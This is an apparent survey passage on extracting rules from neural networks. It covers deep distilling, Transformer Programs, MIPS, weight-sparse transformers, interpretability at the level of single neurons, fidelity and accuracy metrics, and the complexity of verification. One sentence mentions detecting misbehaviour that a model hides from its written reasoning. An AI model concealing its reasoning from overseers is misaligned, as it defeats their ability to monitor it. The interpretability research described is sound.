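These tasks have short, exact rules, and the training examples show them unusually clearly. For example, Blazek and Lin placed the salesman's next city at distance 0 "in order to teach a generalizable rule". VentureBeat lists this as one promising use of essence networks, which can learn from "limited, idealistic data" and then handle much more complex cases. That is useful if a teacher knows what a clear example looks like, but a biologist who doesn't yet know the rule cannot choose examples that isolate it.

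The network also depends on how the program groups the examples. When Blazek and Lin taught a network all 16 logical functions of two inputs, they had to double the scale of the inputs to get consistent groups. The designer chooses the number of groups, usually by testing several settings. With too few groups, one group may contain examples that no single boundary can separate from another class, but adding groups greatly increases the number of pairs. With 1,000 classes and one group in each, the first layer would start with 499,500 neurons.

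### Handwriting and other noisy data

Blazek and Lin did test larger data sets, including MNIST. These are the error rates in percent:

| Data | Training images | Essence network | Gradient-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 50,000 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Convex shapes | 50,000 | 6.93 | 7.06 |
| MNIST, no convolution | 60,000 | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 60,000 | 2.35 | 1.03 |
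| MNIST, large convolutional network | 60,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

They call the accuracy comparable, which is fair for convex shapes and the large convolutional network. On the other three tasks, the essence network made 1.7 to 11 times as many errors. Even MNIST is small and tidy by current standards.

The digit networks are easier to inspect than ordinary ones. A first-layer neuron might separate one style of 4 from one style of 9, and its weights, drawn as an image, show which pixels favour each. When Blazek and Lin deleted second-layer neurons one at a time, the essence network failed on one digit after another, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell haphazardly. But knowing what a neuron is for doesn't provide a rule, because each neuron still adds up hundreds of pixel values with different weights. Blazek and Lin gave no code for these networks. Loops can shorten a network's code only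 if its weights repeat, and there is little reason to expect that in handwriting detectors.

In The Gradient's *How Aristotle is Fixing Deep Learning's Flaws*, Blazek argues that ordinary deep networks are black boxes mainly because their individual neurons don't make meaningful distinctions. In this view, gradient descent only adjusts a network's answers and does not search for general principles, so the neurons draw loose distinctions between unrelated examples. The line and salesman tasks support this for small networks. The argument is less convincing for gradient descent in general, because networks that Papazov and colleagues trained with gradient descent learned exact addition from 25 worked examples, and *Opening the AI Black Box* describes Python code recovered from recurrent networks trained in the ordinary way.

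### Reception and later work

Independent comment on deep distilling has been brief. *Distilling data into code* (Bakarji, 2024) presents it as a way to make what networks learn easier to interpret. *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022) says essence networks partly overcome the unpredictability of gradient training, but calls their logical reasoning "still insufficient". No other group seems to have published a replication of deep distilling or applied it to a large, noisy data set.

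More recent work on setting weights without training often starts from known rules instead of examples. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), AI models write the weights of networks that play unfamiliar games, and the researchers compare them with ordinary programs and with networks trained by example. But constructed weights are not always readable. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* includes recurrent networks whose units a program has shuffled and rescaled to hide their design. A frontier AI model still passed all 478 tests on constructed weights, while its average pass rate on learned weights fell from 100 to 84 percent as the tasks became harder.

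Lin aims to find rules in biological data, such as how a DNA sequence determines the way molecules interact. The US National Institutes of Health is funding Lin's research on such problems until 2028, under the title *Discovering interpretable mechanisms explaining high dimensional biomolecular data*. Biological data would be a much harder test of the method than lines and city maps, because the measurements are noisy and nobody knows the rules in advance.

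## Transformers trained or analysed as programs

Deep distilling works on networks specially built by a program, whereas nearly all current language models are transformers trained by gradient descent. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer changes the numbers in these lists by adding to them. Attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head computes three shorter lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the other tokens' keys and gives the token an average of their values, weighted towards those whose keys match best. Feed-forward layers, made of ordinary neurons, then process each token's list separately.

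An attention head is hard to state as a rule when it averages over many tokens or reads a mixture of everything that earlier layers have written. One solution is to train a transformer so that it ends up doing neither.

### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that convert to Python. Each token's list of numbers becomes a set of named variables, such as the token itself and its position, and each variable has a fixed number of possible values. The heads obey four restrictions:

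- A head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value.
- For each value of the query variable, exactly one value of the key variable counts as a match.
- The head copies from a single token, the nearest match. If nothing matches, it copies from a marker at the start of the sequence.
- It stores the result in a new variable, so it never overwrites anything.

Some heads count matches instead of copying, and each feed-forward layer becomes a set of lookup tables. During training, each choice is represented by probabilities over its options, which gradient descent can adjust, much as in the networks of logic gates. These probabilities concentrate on fewer options as training goes on, and the finished program keeps only the most probable option for each choice.

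The simplest example is a task in which letters and digits alternate. When a letter appears for a second time, the model has to output the digit that followed it before, so the answer for "a1b2b2a" is 1. The trained model has two heads and made no errors on its test set. The first head copies the preceding token. The second converts to the following code, with the names simplified:

```
def match(token, previous):
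    if token == "a": return previous == "a"
    if token == "b": return previous == "b"
    if token == "c": return previous == "c"
    if token == "d": return previous == "d"
    return previous == BLANK
```

For the last "a" in the example, the head attends to the 1, because it comes straight after an "a", and copies it. If the letter is new, nothing matches, so the head copies the start marker and the model outputs "unknown".

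In the first head's code, the last position in the longest sequences attends to the start marker instead of its neighbour. This does no harm, because the last position always holds a letter, and only the digits need a record of what came before them. Such a detail would be very hard to notice in the weights of an ordinary transformer.

### Results, and what happens on longer inputs

Friedman and colleagues tested seven small tasks, with sequences of at most 16 tokens for brackets and 8 for the rest. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, repeated the tests, added others and also counted how often the whole answer was right. The table gives the best program for each task:

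| Task | Tokens right, 2023 (%) | Tokens right, 2026 (%) | Whole answers right, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 100.0 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Check one kind of bracket | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Check two kinds of brackets | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Add two numbers | – | 75.12 | 2.73 |

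The addition program gets three-quarters of its tokens right and almost no sums.

Accuracy also falls as inputs get longer and the vocabulary grows. This happens to ordinary transformers too, but Friedman and colleagues found that the programs' accuracy fell much faster, and in the hardest setting it was more than 50 percentage points lower. They mainly blame training, because they could write a perfect program of this kind by hand for many of the tasks. Lan and colleagues' genetic search had the same problem with brackets.

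Accuracy also drops when soft choices become discrete. At one point in a training run on addition, the soft model got 90.5 percent of whole answers right, while the program Lee and colleagues extracted from the same weights got 14.2 percent. Further training towards discrete choices lowered the soft model's accuracy to 56.1 percent.

### Can people read the programs?

The programs that work are not always the ones a person would write. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines that relies partly on where each symbol is likely to end up. One of its attention heads looks for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. If the head finds that symbol, the program becomes more likely to output it at that position.

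"More likely" comes from the last step, which isn't discrete. As in FLARE, each variable adds points to each possible answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. Lee and colleagues traced this calculation in a program that ranks symbols by frequency. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. Before the last contribution, 3 led 4 for the second position by 15.894 points to 15.797. Then a head that had correctly counted four 4s subtracted 8.584 points from 3 but only 1.445 from 4. Each step is easy to check, but no rule explains the weights. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned heads and tables, and Lee and colleagues explained particular errors without recovering the full algorithm.

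Reading the code was more useful for the counting task. One program with a perfect test score failed on an input of seven 4s. It counted all seven correctly but answered six, because no training example had needed the answer seven and the program had no label for it. Another program for the same task was wrong on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, about one in 8,000, which a random test can easily miss. Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and retrained the model from five starting points, and all five versions were right on every possible input.

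Friedman and colleagues also tried a real-language task, marking the names of people, places and organisations in news reports. Their program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for always giving a word its most common label. It represents each word with four variables, each with 32 possible values. One of its rules makes the label "place" more likely if the previous word has a value shared by "at" and "In". This is sensible, but "Saturday" and "match" have the same value. Another value groups "German" with "television" and "newspaper". A reader can tell from the code exactly when a condition holds, but still has to work out what the condition means.

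These are complete programs for small models, which makes them the closest thing to a full rule set for any transformer discussed here. However, the restrictions must be in place from the start of training, so the method cannot convert an existing language model.

### Python from recurrent networks

*Opening the AI Black Box* introduced a method called MIPS, which starts from networks trained without such restrictions. The networks are recurrent and very small, and the procedure has four steps:

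1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest one that gets every test case right.
2. Rewrite its hidden state in simpler coordinates, and round any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states for many inputs. If they form tight clusters, treat each cluster as a combination of bits. If they lie on a regular grid, treat each point as a set of whole numbers.
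4. Find a short formula for each table of states and outputs, and put the formulas into a Python loop.

The change of coordinates matters because many different sets of weights give exactly the same behaviour. For example, one network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without the change, its code used five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and nearly every line mixed several of them. With the change, each variable passed its value to the next, and the output was the sum of all five.

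In one dimension, the third step finds a common spacing. Hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so the program can treat them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the digit just written and the carry. The resulting code takes three bits, the two input digits and the old carry. It sets the next digit to 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the new carry to 1 if at least two are. The researchers used a proof checker to confirm that this code adds binary numbers of any length, but the proof does not cover the network itself.

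MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The 62 exclude tasks that the networks could not learn perfectly, so all the failures occurred in extraction. Thirteen of the solved tasks only require repeating a recent input or adding up the last few. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from early 2024, solved 30 tasks from examples alone. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, though this is weak evidence about current models.

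Some failures happened because noise put a few wrong numbers into the table, so no short formula fitted it. Others were more fundamental. To find which number had appeared most often, the networks kept a graded quantity, as Primozic's bracket counter had done, instead of moving between separate states. Weiss and colleagues' automata, learned by querying a network, also need a manageable number of states. MIPS's largest hidden state had 81 numbers, and the researchers left transformers for later work. A language model's internal state is far larger, and there is no reason to expect it to form a few clusters, so MIPS is very far from being able to extract rules from one.

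### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) came closer to ordinary language models by limiting the number of connections instead of the kind of operation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code in the usual way, except that after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made it large enough.

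To measure how readable the result was, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it. They used a second round of training, with a relative of the straight-through estimator, to choose which neurons and other internal values to remove, and fixed each removed value at its average. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

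These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary transformer that was equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit for a task badly damaged performance on that task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is positive for either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it, which determines how the model ends the string. This amounts to the rule "if the string began with a double mark, end it with a double mark; otherwise, end it with a single mark".

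The four main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the rule uses only nine of them. Some of the circuit's neurons also respond to other things in ordinary code. The rule explains how the network does this task, but not what the other 32 connections do.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, and another compares the result with a threshold. Because the average shrinks as the text gets longer, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The model did fail on them, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list could also cause the sparse model to make a mistake. The circuit computes a graded quantity and is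 only roughly a rule about brackets, but understanding it was enough to find errors that the original test did not include.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a given model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also had to do much of the analysis by hand, spending about a day on each of three circuits chosen because they looked simple.

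They do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model. As a partial alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are evidence that the two models represent these features in related ways, but both tests are preliminary and used the same ordinary model, which has only four layers.

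A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. A list of explained weights is not a rule set, because one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

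### Rules for attention in an existing model

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), a later paper by the Princeton group behind Transformer Programs, tries to describe attention in a normally trained model with rules. Many researchers start by training a second network to re-express a model's internal values as a combination of a few learned patterns, called features. This shows which texts activate a feature, but a person still has to guess what those texts have in common. The paper instead extracts rules for the features of attention layers and measures how well the rules approximate them.

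Fairly simple rules approximated some features reasonably well, while others were hard to describe concisely. The researchers call this a first step and say future work needs more types of rules and better features. Even a perfect rule for every feature would cover only the attention layers, and someone would still have to combine the rules to explain what the model outputs.

### Single neurons in ordinary language models

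Learned features became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, much as Thrun had warned in 1994. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was a misreading. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

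In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools, newer models and the definition of a job each explain some of the difference. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a single job that branched out, while a stricter reader might count two. The essay acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and describes itself as a working hypothesis.

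Cammarata's colleagues followed it with a study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents describe neurons in words. Using a description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell from a passage on a specific topic such as Colorado. In a harder test, they silenced a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions.

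A network that uses many neurons for each token is hard to reduce to a short rule set. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if each model's loss may rise by 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A complete explanation of one predicted token would therefore involve more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron were perfectly clear.

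Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with learned features.

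Together, these results are good evidence against the claim that single units have no meaning of their own, at least for the feed-forward layers of the models tested. Thrun's reason for distrusting rules read from one unit at a time still applies. In the earlier example, the units for a + b and a − b each have a clear meaning, but reading them separately is misleading. The facts in Shone and Dunlap's work can also be read only from many neurons together.

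The evidence is also mostly about neurons, which are only one part of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the lists of numbers that pass between layers but not in the neurons. If so, a neuron may have a clear effect but a firing condition that is hard to read from its input weights. In any case, a verbal description such as "mentions of Colorado" is looser than a rule's condition, which either holds or doesn't.

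Neurons can be useful without a full rule set. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

Other researchers doubt that complete explanations are much closer. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Nobody seems to have published a full rule set for any deployed language model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team, one of the largest groups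 working towards such an account, used to aim mainly to break models down completely into understandable parts. It has since shifted towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

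## How extracted rules are tested

Most studies of rule extraction report fidelity, accuracy, or both, along with the number of rules. A rule set can do well on any one of these measures and still describe the network badly.

### What fidelity and accuracy leave open

Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases with two possible answers, and the extracted rules agree with it on 950. On the other 50 cases, exactly one of them is right. If the network is right on all 50, the rules are right on 850 cases overall, and if it is wrong on all 50, they are right on 950. Rules with 95 percent fidelity to this network can therefore have any accuracy from 85 to 95 percent. Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence of fidelity. If the network and the rules are each right on 900 cases, they may agree on all 1,000 or on only 800, depending on whether they make the same 100 errors.

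As with the sepsis trees, high fidelity can mean little when one answer is rare. If a network answers "yes" on 20 of 1,000 inputs, the rule "always no" has a fidelity of 98 percent, and so does a rule set that finds 15 of the 20 but also answers "yes" on 15 inputs where the network answers "no." Calculating fidelity separately for each answer shows the difference. "Always no" agrees with none of the network's "yes" answers, while the rule set agrees with 75 percent of them and 98.5 percent of the "no" answers.

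*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses the F1 score for this purpose, treating the network's answers as correct. In the example, the constant rule scores 0 for "yes" and the second rule set scores 0.6.

### Which inputs to test

Fidelity is an average, so it depends on the choice of inputs. If rules agree with a network on 99 percent of typical inputs and 60 percent of unusual ones, and 5 percent of inputs are unusual, overall fidelity is 97 percent. The unusual inputs may be the ones that most need explaining. Fidelity should also be measured separately on inputs the network gets wrong, because the extracted rules can avoid most of the network's errors, as Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules did.

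Some researchers draw test inputs at random from the full range of each variable. With ten variables, if the real data fill half of each range, only about one random input in 1,024 falls in the region where the data lie. Fidelity on these inputs therefore reflects almost entirely cases that never occur. Testing this way helps show how a network behaves on strange inputs, but it can't replace measuring fidelity on real data.

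The test inputs must also be new. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) describes a program that builds a rule by repeatedly adding the condition that most increases fidelity on the training examples. The rule's fidelity on those examples will usually be higher than its fidelity on new inputs.

When a network controls something, such as a car, each action affects the situations that come next. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) therefore distinguishes fidelity in the situations the network gets into from fidelity in those the rules lead to when they are in control. In one experiment with decision trees that imitated driving programs, the largest trees were right on over 99.9 percent of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A single unusual move can take a tree into situations that the test data do not contain.

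### Zhou's argument that fidelity and accuracy conflict

In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed judging rules by their fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, and many later researchers tried to do well on all four. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) argued that fidelity and accuracy are different aims that can conflict. Zhou and colleagues had written a program that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with one setting, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy with another. It was unclear which setting to prefer.

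When the network gets a case wrong, rules that copy its error lose accuracy, while rules that give the right answer lose fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy, so if a rule set is more accurate than the network, making it fully faithful will make it less accurate.

Zhou concluded that researchers should decide what the rules are for. Fidelity doesn't matter if the aim is an accurate model that people can read, because the network is only a tool for finding it. If the aim is to understand the network, accuracy doesn't matter, and rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable because they fail to show how it works.

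Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the extracted rules are right and the network is wrong. When Craven and Shavlik's promoter tree disagreed with its network, the network was right more often. Correcting the tree where the network was right would have raised the tree's fidelity to about 94 percent and its accuracy to about 96 percent. Copying the network in the remaining disagreements as well would have raised fidelity to 100 percent but lowered accuracy to the network's 90.6 percent. Many extracted rule sets could still improve on both measures.

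Bewley agrees with Zhou that there is no sensible compromise between the aims, and criticises researchers who train a tree to imitate a network and then judge it by how well it performs the task. *Fidex and FidexGlo* argues instead that a good explanation must both describe a model and be able to replace it to some extent. But rules with high fidelity already predict the network's answers, so this requirement conflicts with Zhou's second aim only if the rules must also correct the network's errors.

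*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) applies Zhou's distinction to models made of many decision trees. It finds that earlier methods for extracting rules from these models were compared on accuracy but not fidelity. It also discusses internal fidelity, or whether the rules reach their answers in the same way as the model. For example, if two inputs are nearly always equal, the rules may use one and the model the other, yet both give the same answers on the test data. One can compare how heavily the rules and the model rely on each input, but internal fidelity remains hard to measure.

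### Size and understanding

The number of conditions leaves out much of what makes rules easy or hard to follow. Three rules with 20 conditions each and 20 rules with three conditions each both have 60 conditions, but they are not equally easy to use. How the rules combine also matters. If the 20 short rules are independent, a person can explain a decision by reading one rule that applies. If they form an ordered list, the last rule applies only when the first 19 have failed, so explaining a decision may require checking all 60 conditions. In a system like FLARE, where every rule can add points, a full explanation has to include all the rules that contributed.

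*RuleMatrix* (2018) found that sampling more inputs from a network generally raised the fidelity of the extracted rule list but made the list much longer. It suggests stopping at a limit such as 60 rules, and it presents a visual display to help people read the list. Such a limit is a judgment about what people can follow, so only tests with people can show whether it is right.

Stan and colleagues stress that writing an explanation in logic does not by itself make it understandable. They cite a 2019 study by Booth and colleagues, which found that the logical format affects how well people can interpret the same kind of content. For instance, an "or" of "and" clauses may be easier or harder to follow than an "and" of "or" clauses. They also cite 2021 work by Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, which suggests that linking the conditions to familiar concepts from the field could make extracted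 explanations easier to understand. Counting the conditions in an explanation does not measure the effect of either its format or its use of familiar concepts.

Stan and colleagues report that few studies use human participants. In a direct test, researchers would give people the rules and some new inputs, ask them to predict the network's answers, and record their errors and the time they took. Researchers could also plant a faulty condition in the rules and ask people to find it. This second task is closer to what an auditor does, and someone who applies rules correctly may still fail to notice that one of them makes no sense.

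### Stability when training is repeated

In the 1995 list of criteria, consistency means that rules extracted after different training runs give the same answers, even if the rules themselves differ. For example, if the inputs include height in both centimetres and inches, one run may produce a rule about centimetres and another an equivalent rule about inches. If two inputs are only correlated, such as income and education, the rules could give nearly the same answers but very different reasons for refusing a loan.

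It therefore helps to compare the rules' conditions as well as their answers, and to repeat the extraction on the same network before retraining it. If the rules change while the network stays the same, the extraction method is unstable. If they change only after retraining, the networks may have learned different things. Stability alone is not evidence of quality, since a method that always returns the rule "always no" is stable.

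### Proof instead of sampling

A rule that is wrong on 0.3 percent of inputs has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Lee and colleagues' faulty counting program, which is wrong on about one input in 8,000, would pass all 1,000 tests 88 percent of the time. They could try every input, but when inputs can be any real number this is impossible, and the alternative is to prove that the rule holds.

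Wurm's proof that this is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks starts from satisfiability, a well-known hard problem. A formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c)" is made of clauses with three parts each, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Wurm converts any such formula into a network and a rule. In the steps below, clip(z) replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, which a few ReLU units can do.

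1. Create one input for each variable.
2. For each variable x, compute clip(2x − 1) to represent "x" and clip(1 − 2x) to represent "not x".
3. For each clause, add the values of its three parts and clip the sum.
4. Add up the values of all q clauses, subtract q − 1, and replace a negative result with 0. This is the output.
5. Ask whether the following rule holds: "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1".

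If all three inputs in the example are 1, both clauses equal 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 and the rule is false. In general, any assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula is a counterexample to the rule.

Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot produce a false counterexample. An input of 0.8 gives 0.6 for "x" and 0 for "not x", and an input of 0.5 gives 0 for both, so the two are never positive together. If the formula cannot be satisfied, rounding every input to 0 or 1 makes at least one clause false. All three parts of that clause had the value 0 before rounding. The remaining clauses add up to at most q − 1, so the output is 0.

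The rule therefore holds exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. A fast method for checking every rule would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and nobody has found one. The network doesn't have to be large. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a tidier version with 4n + 2m + 1 units for n variables and m clauses, or 1,201 units for 100 variables and 400 clauses.

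If a rule extracted from a ReLU network is false, there is always a short proof that it is false. The proof lists which ReLU units are active and which of the rule's inequalities hold, which reduces the network to a set of linear equations and inequalities. A standard algorithm can then quickly confirm that a counterexample exists, but finding the right combination of active units is hard.

The result also covers M-of-N rules, rules about weighted sums, and monotonicity rules such as "raising the income never turns a yes into a no". It extends to Boolean networks, whose units are step functions with weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. In Wurm's proof for ordinary rules on these networks, the rule's condition contains the whole formula, so the proof does not show that short rules are hard to check. But a Boolean network can also compute the formula itself, and then even the rule "the output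 is always 0" is hard to check. Whole-number weights make single units easier to read, but rules are still hard to check.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that checking a property for every input remains co-NP-complete even for ReLU networks only four units wide. Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, adding random noise to every weight does not make exact checking fast on average, so the difficulty does not depend on finely tuned weights.

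### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

Even if no network is available, one can ask whether a set of rules makes sense as a whole. Wurm calls a rule set consistent if some network obeys all of its rules, which has nothing to do with the stability described above. A rule set is exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for every input. These examples have one input x and one output:

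| Rules | Consistent? | Exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|
| If x ≤ 0, the output is 0. If x ≥ 0, the output is 0. | Yes | Yes |
| If x ≤ 0, the output is 0. | Yes | No, the output for x = 2 could be anything |
| If x ≤ 0, the output is 0. If −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the output is 1. | No, x = 0 would need two outputs | No, the output for x = 2 could be anything |

Wurm proves that both properties are co-NP-hard to check for if-then rules, rules about weighted sums and M-of-N rules, with consistency judged against ReLU networks. Checking either property is therefore at least as hard as checking a single rule, and may be harder. For consistency, the proof combines the rule "the output is always 0" with rules that require the output to equal the truth value of a formula whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. A network can satisfy all of these rules only if the formula is never true.

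Sets of monotonicity rules are easy to check but uninformative. A network that always gives the same output obeys every such rule, so these sets are always consistent and never exhaustive.

Rules that have each been proven true of the same network are consistent, because the network's outputs satisfy them all, so consistency needs a separate check mainly when the rules come from sampling. Adding a default answer for all remaining inputs easily makes a rule set exhaustive, but it doesn't explain how the network handles those inputs. The share of inputs that fall to the default rule is more informative than whether the set is exhaustive.

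Wurm also proves a limit on what rules can express. If only one ReLU network function satisfies a finite set of if-then, weighted-sum or M-of-N rules, that function must be constant. Wherever the output varies smoothly, it can be shifted slightly without breaking any rule, so other functions satisfy the rules too. This limit applies to graded outputs. Rules can still completely describe the classes a network assigns, and *NN2Rules* can provide such a description.

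### What verification tools can prove

Although checking a rule is hard in the worst case, it is easy for many networks and rules. Verification tools usually start by calculating limits on each unit's output. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the rule is "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is at most 1.5". Each ReLU is at most 1, so the first limit on the output is 2, which is too high to prove the rule. The tool then splits the range at 0. In each half, one ReLU is always 0, so the output is at most 1 and the rule holds. If k units each need such a split, there can be 2ᵏ cases, but good limits often make most of the splits unnecessary.

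In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The table gives its results on six sets of problems.

| Networks | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
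|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings, 300 units | Outputs for given ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers, 1,000 to 4,000 weights | Safety in every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Networks built from random satisfiability problems | No satisfying choice exists | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Photo classifier, 138 million weights | Same answer after small changes to a photo | 18 | 0 | 0 |
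| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | Same answer after small changes to a photo | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be difficult | Same answer after small changes to a photo | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The third row shows most clearly that problems that are hard in the worst case can still be solved in practice. Its 100 networks encode the same kind of formula as Wurm's proof, with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them. The first two rows are closest to checking extracted rules, because their properties cover whole ranges of inputs. For the aircraft networks, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

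The photo classifier is far larger, but the properties checked for it concern only small changes to particular pictures. A rule like "every image with a bed and a pillow is a bedroom" would cover many more inputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes verifying networks of more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge. Networks with weights of 1 and −1 can also be hard to verify. Only three tools settled any of the traffic-sign cases, and none proved a property.

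An extracted if-then rule suits these tools because its conditions give the range of inputs and its conclusion gives the property to check. The competition's newer file format also allows comparing two runs of the same network, which monotonicity rules require. In a separate part of the competition, four tools refuted all 50 monotonicity properties of the aircraft networks.

The tools make mistakes too. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the fourth-placed tool. Rounding is another problem, because many tools analyse the network as if its arithmetic were exact, while the computer running it rounds the results. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can verify. If a tool reaches its time limit, the rule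 remains undecided and should not count as true.

### What to report about extracted rules

A report on extracted rules should state:

1. whether the rules are meant to replace the network or to describe it
2. how the researchers trained the network, how accurate it is, and which version they used
3. the number of test cases in which both the network and the rules are right, only the network is, only the rules are, or neither is
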